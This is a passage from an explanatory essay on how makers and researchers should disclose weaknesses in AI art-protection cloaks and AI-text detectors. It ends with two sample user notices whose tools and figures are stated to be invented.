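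Researchers can also address the public directly. LightShed's developers did this in June 2025 through a University of Cambridge announcement, *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025). Such an announcement may reach artists who never look at the tool maker's website.

It's harder to decide how long researchers should wait before making a weakness public. In ordinary software security, they often give a company some weeks to prepare an update, which makes sense because the update protects everyone who installs it. With a cloak, every picture that artists post during the wait has protection that somebody already knows is weak. If, to use invented figures, 10,000 artists each posted two cloaked pictures a week, a 13-week wait would add 260,000 pictures. The update couldn't repair any copies that strangers had saved by then.

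The maker could avoid much of this by publishing a short warning at once. The maker might tell artists that researchers have found a serious weakness in the current version, that details will follow in March, and that they should hold back any work they couldn't bear to see imitated. Copiers would learn that a method exists, though not how it works, and some might be encouraged to look for it.

Developers can keep some details secret and still be honest with users. The Glaze team doesn't publish its source code because it wants to make adaptive attacks harder. In Nightshade's user guide, the team advises artists not to label their pictures as "Nightshaded", because companies that train models could then easily filter them out. Leaving off the label may not help much, though, since LightShed can recognise Nightshade pictures without it. Artists can still learn what both tools do and where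 they are weak.

Hiding a successful attack from users is much harder to justify. They need to know which versions of the tool and kinds of art it affects, how often it works and what to do next. They don't need the attack's code or settings. Researchers can give those to others who want to check the result and to the tool's maker, who needs them, as the Glaze team found when it tried to reproduce the 2024 attack.

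For text detectors, the conflict depends on which error the company has found. Announcing that a detector misses essays by a particular model could help students cheat, but the company has no security reason to delay announcing that it wrongly flags lab reports. A school that learns of these false flags should check its records and tell every student who was accused over a lab report. The company can't do this because it doesn't know what the school did with the scores.

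### Two model notices

The tools, test results and deadlines in both notices are invented. The first is for a cloak.

> ExampleCloak 3.0, last tested on 1 October 2026, makes it harder for someone to train an image generator to imitate your style. It doesn't stop people from saving your pictures or editing them. We tested it on work by 200 artists. Judges rejected the imitations for 150 of them when the copier ignored the cloak, but for only 60 when the copier used ordinary editing software or a removal tool. The cloak did worst on flat, cartoon-like art, where it held up against removal for 5 artists out of 50. You can't see whether the cloak has failed, and finding no imitations doesn't mean it is working. We can't repair a picture that someone has already saved. A new version helps only if you replace your old pictures, and only against people who save them after that. We advise against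 posting a picture if an imitation based on it would do you serious harm. If we confirm that someone has broken this version, the program will show a warning within two days.

The second is for a text detector. The school should give it to students as well as teachers.

> ExampleCheck 5.2, last tested on 1 October 2026, estimates whether AI wrote an English essay of at least 300 words. It can't prove who wrote it. It wrongly flagged 20 out of 10,000 essays that students wrote without AI, and 8 in 1,000 when the students were English learners. When students wrote their own essays and used AI to polish them, it flagged 150 in 1,000. It missed 50 out of 1,000 essays that came straight from a chatbot, and 600 out of 1,000 that someone had reworded to avoid detection, so an essay without a flag may still be AI-written. If AI wrote 20 of 1,000 essays and students wrote the rest without its help,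 the tool would flag about 19 essays correctly and 2 wrongly, or about 8 wrongly if all the students were English learners. Teachers should not report a student because of a flag alone, and should show the student the result and this notice. An update doesn't change old results. If we find a fault, we will tell schools within two days which versions and kinds of essay it affects. Schools should then contact the students concerned and review any decision against them.

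The maker should test a notice before relying on it. It could give the second notice to 50 teachers and ask them whether an unflagged essay might still be AI-written, and roughly how many flags would be wrong in a class of English learners. If 20 of them get either answer wrong, the maker should rewrite the notice and test it on different teachers.
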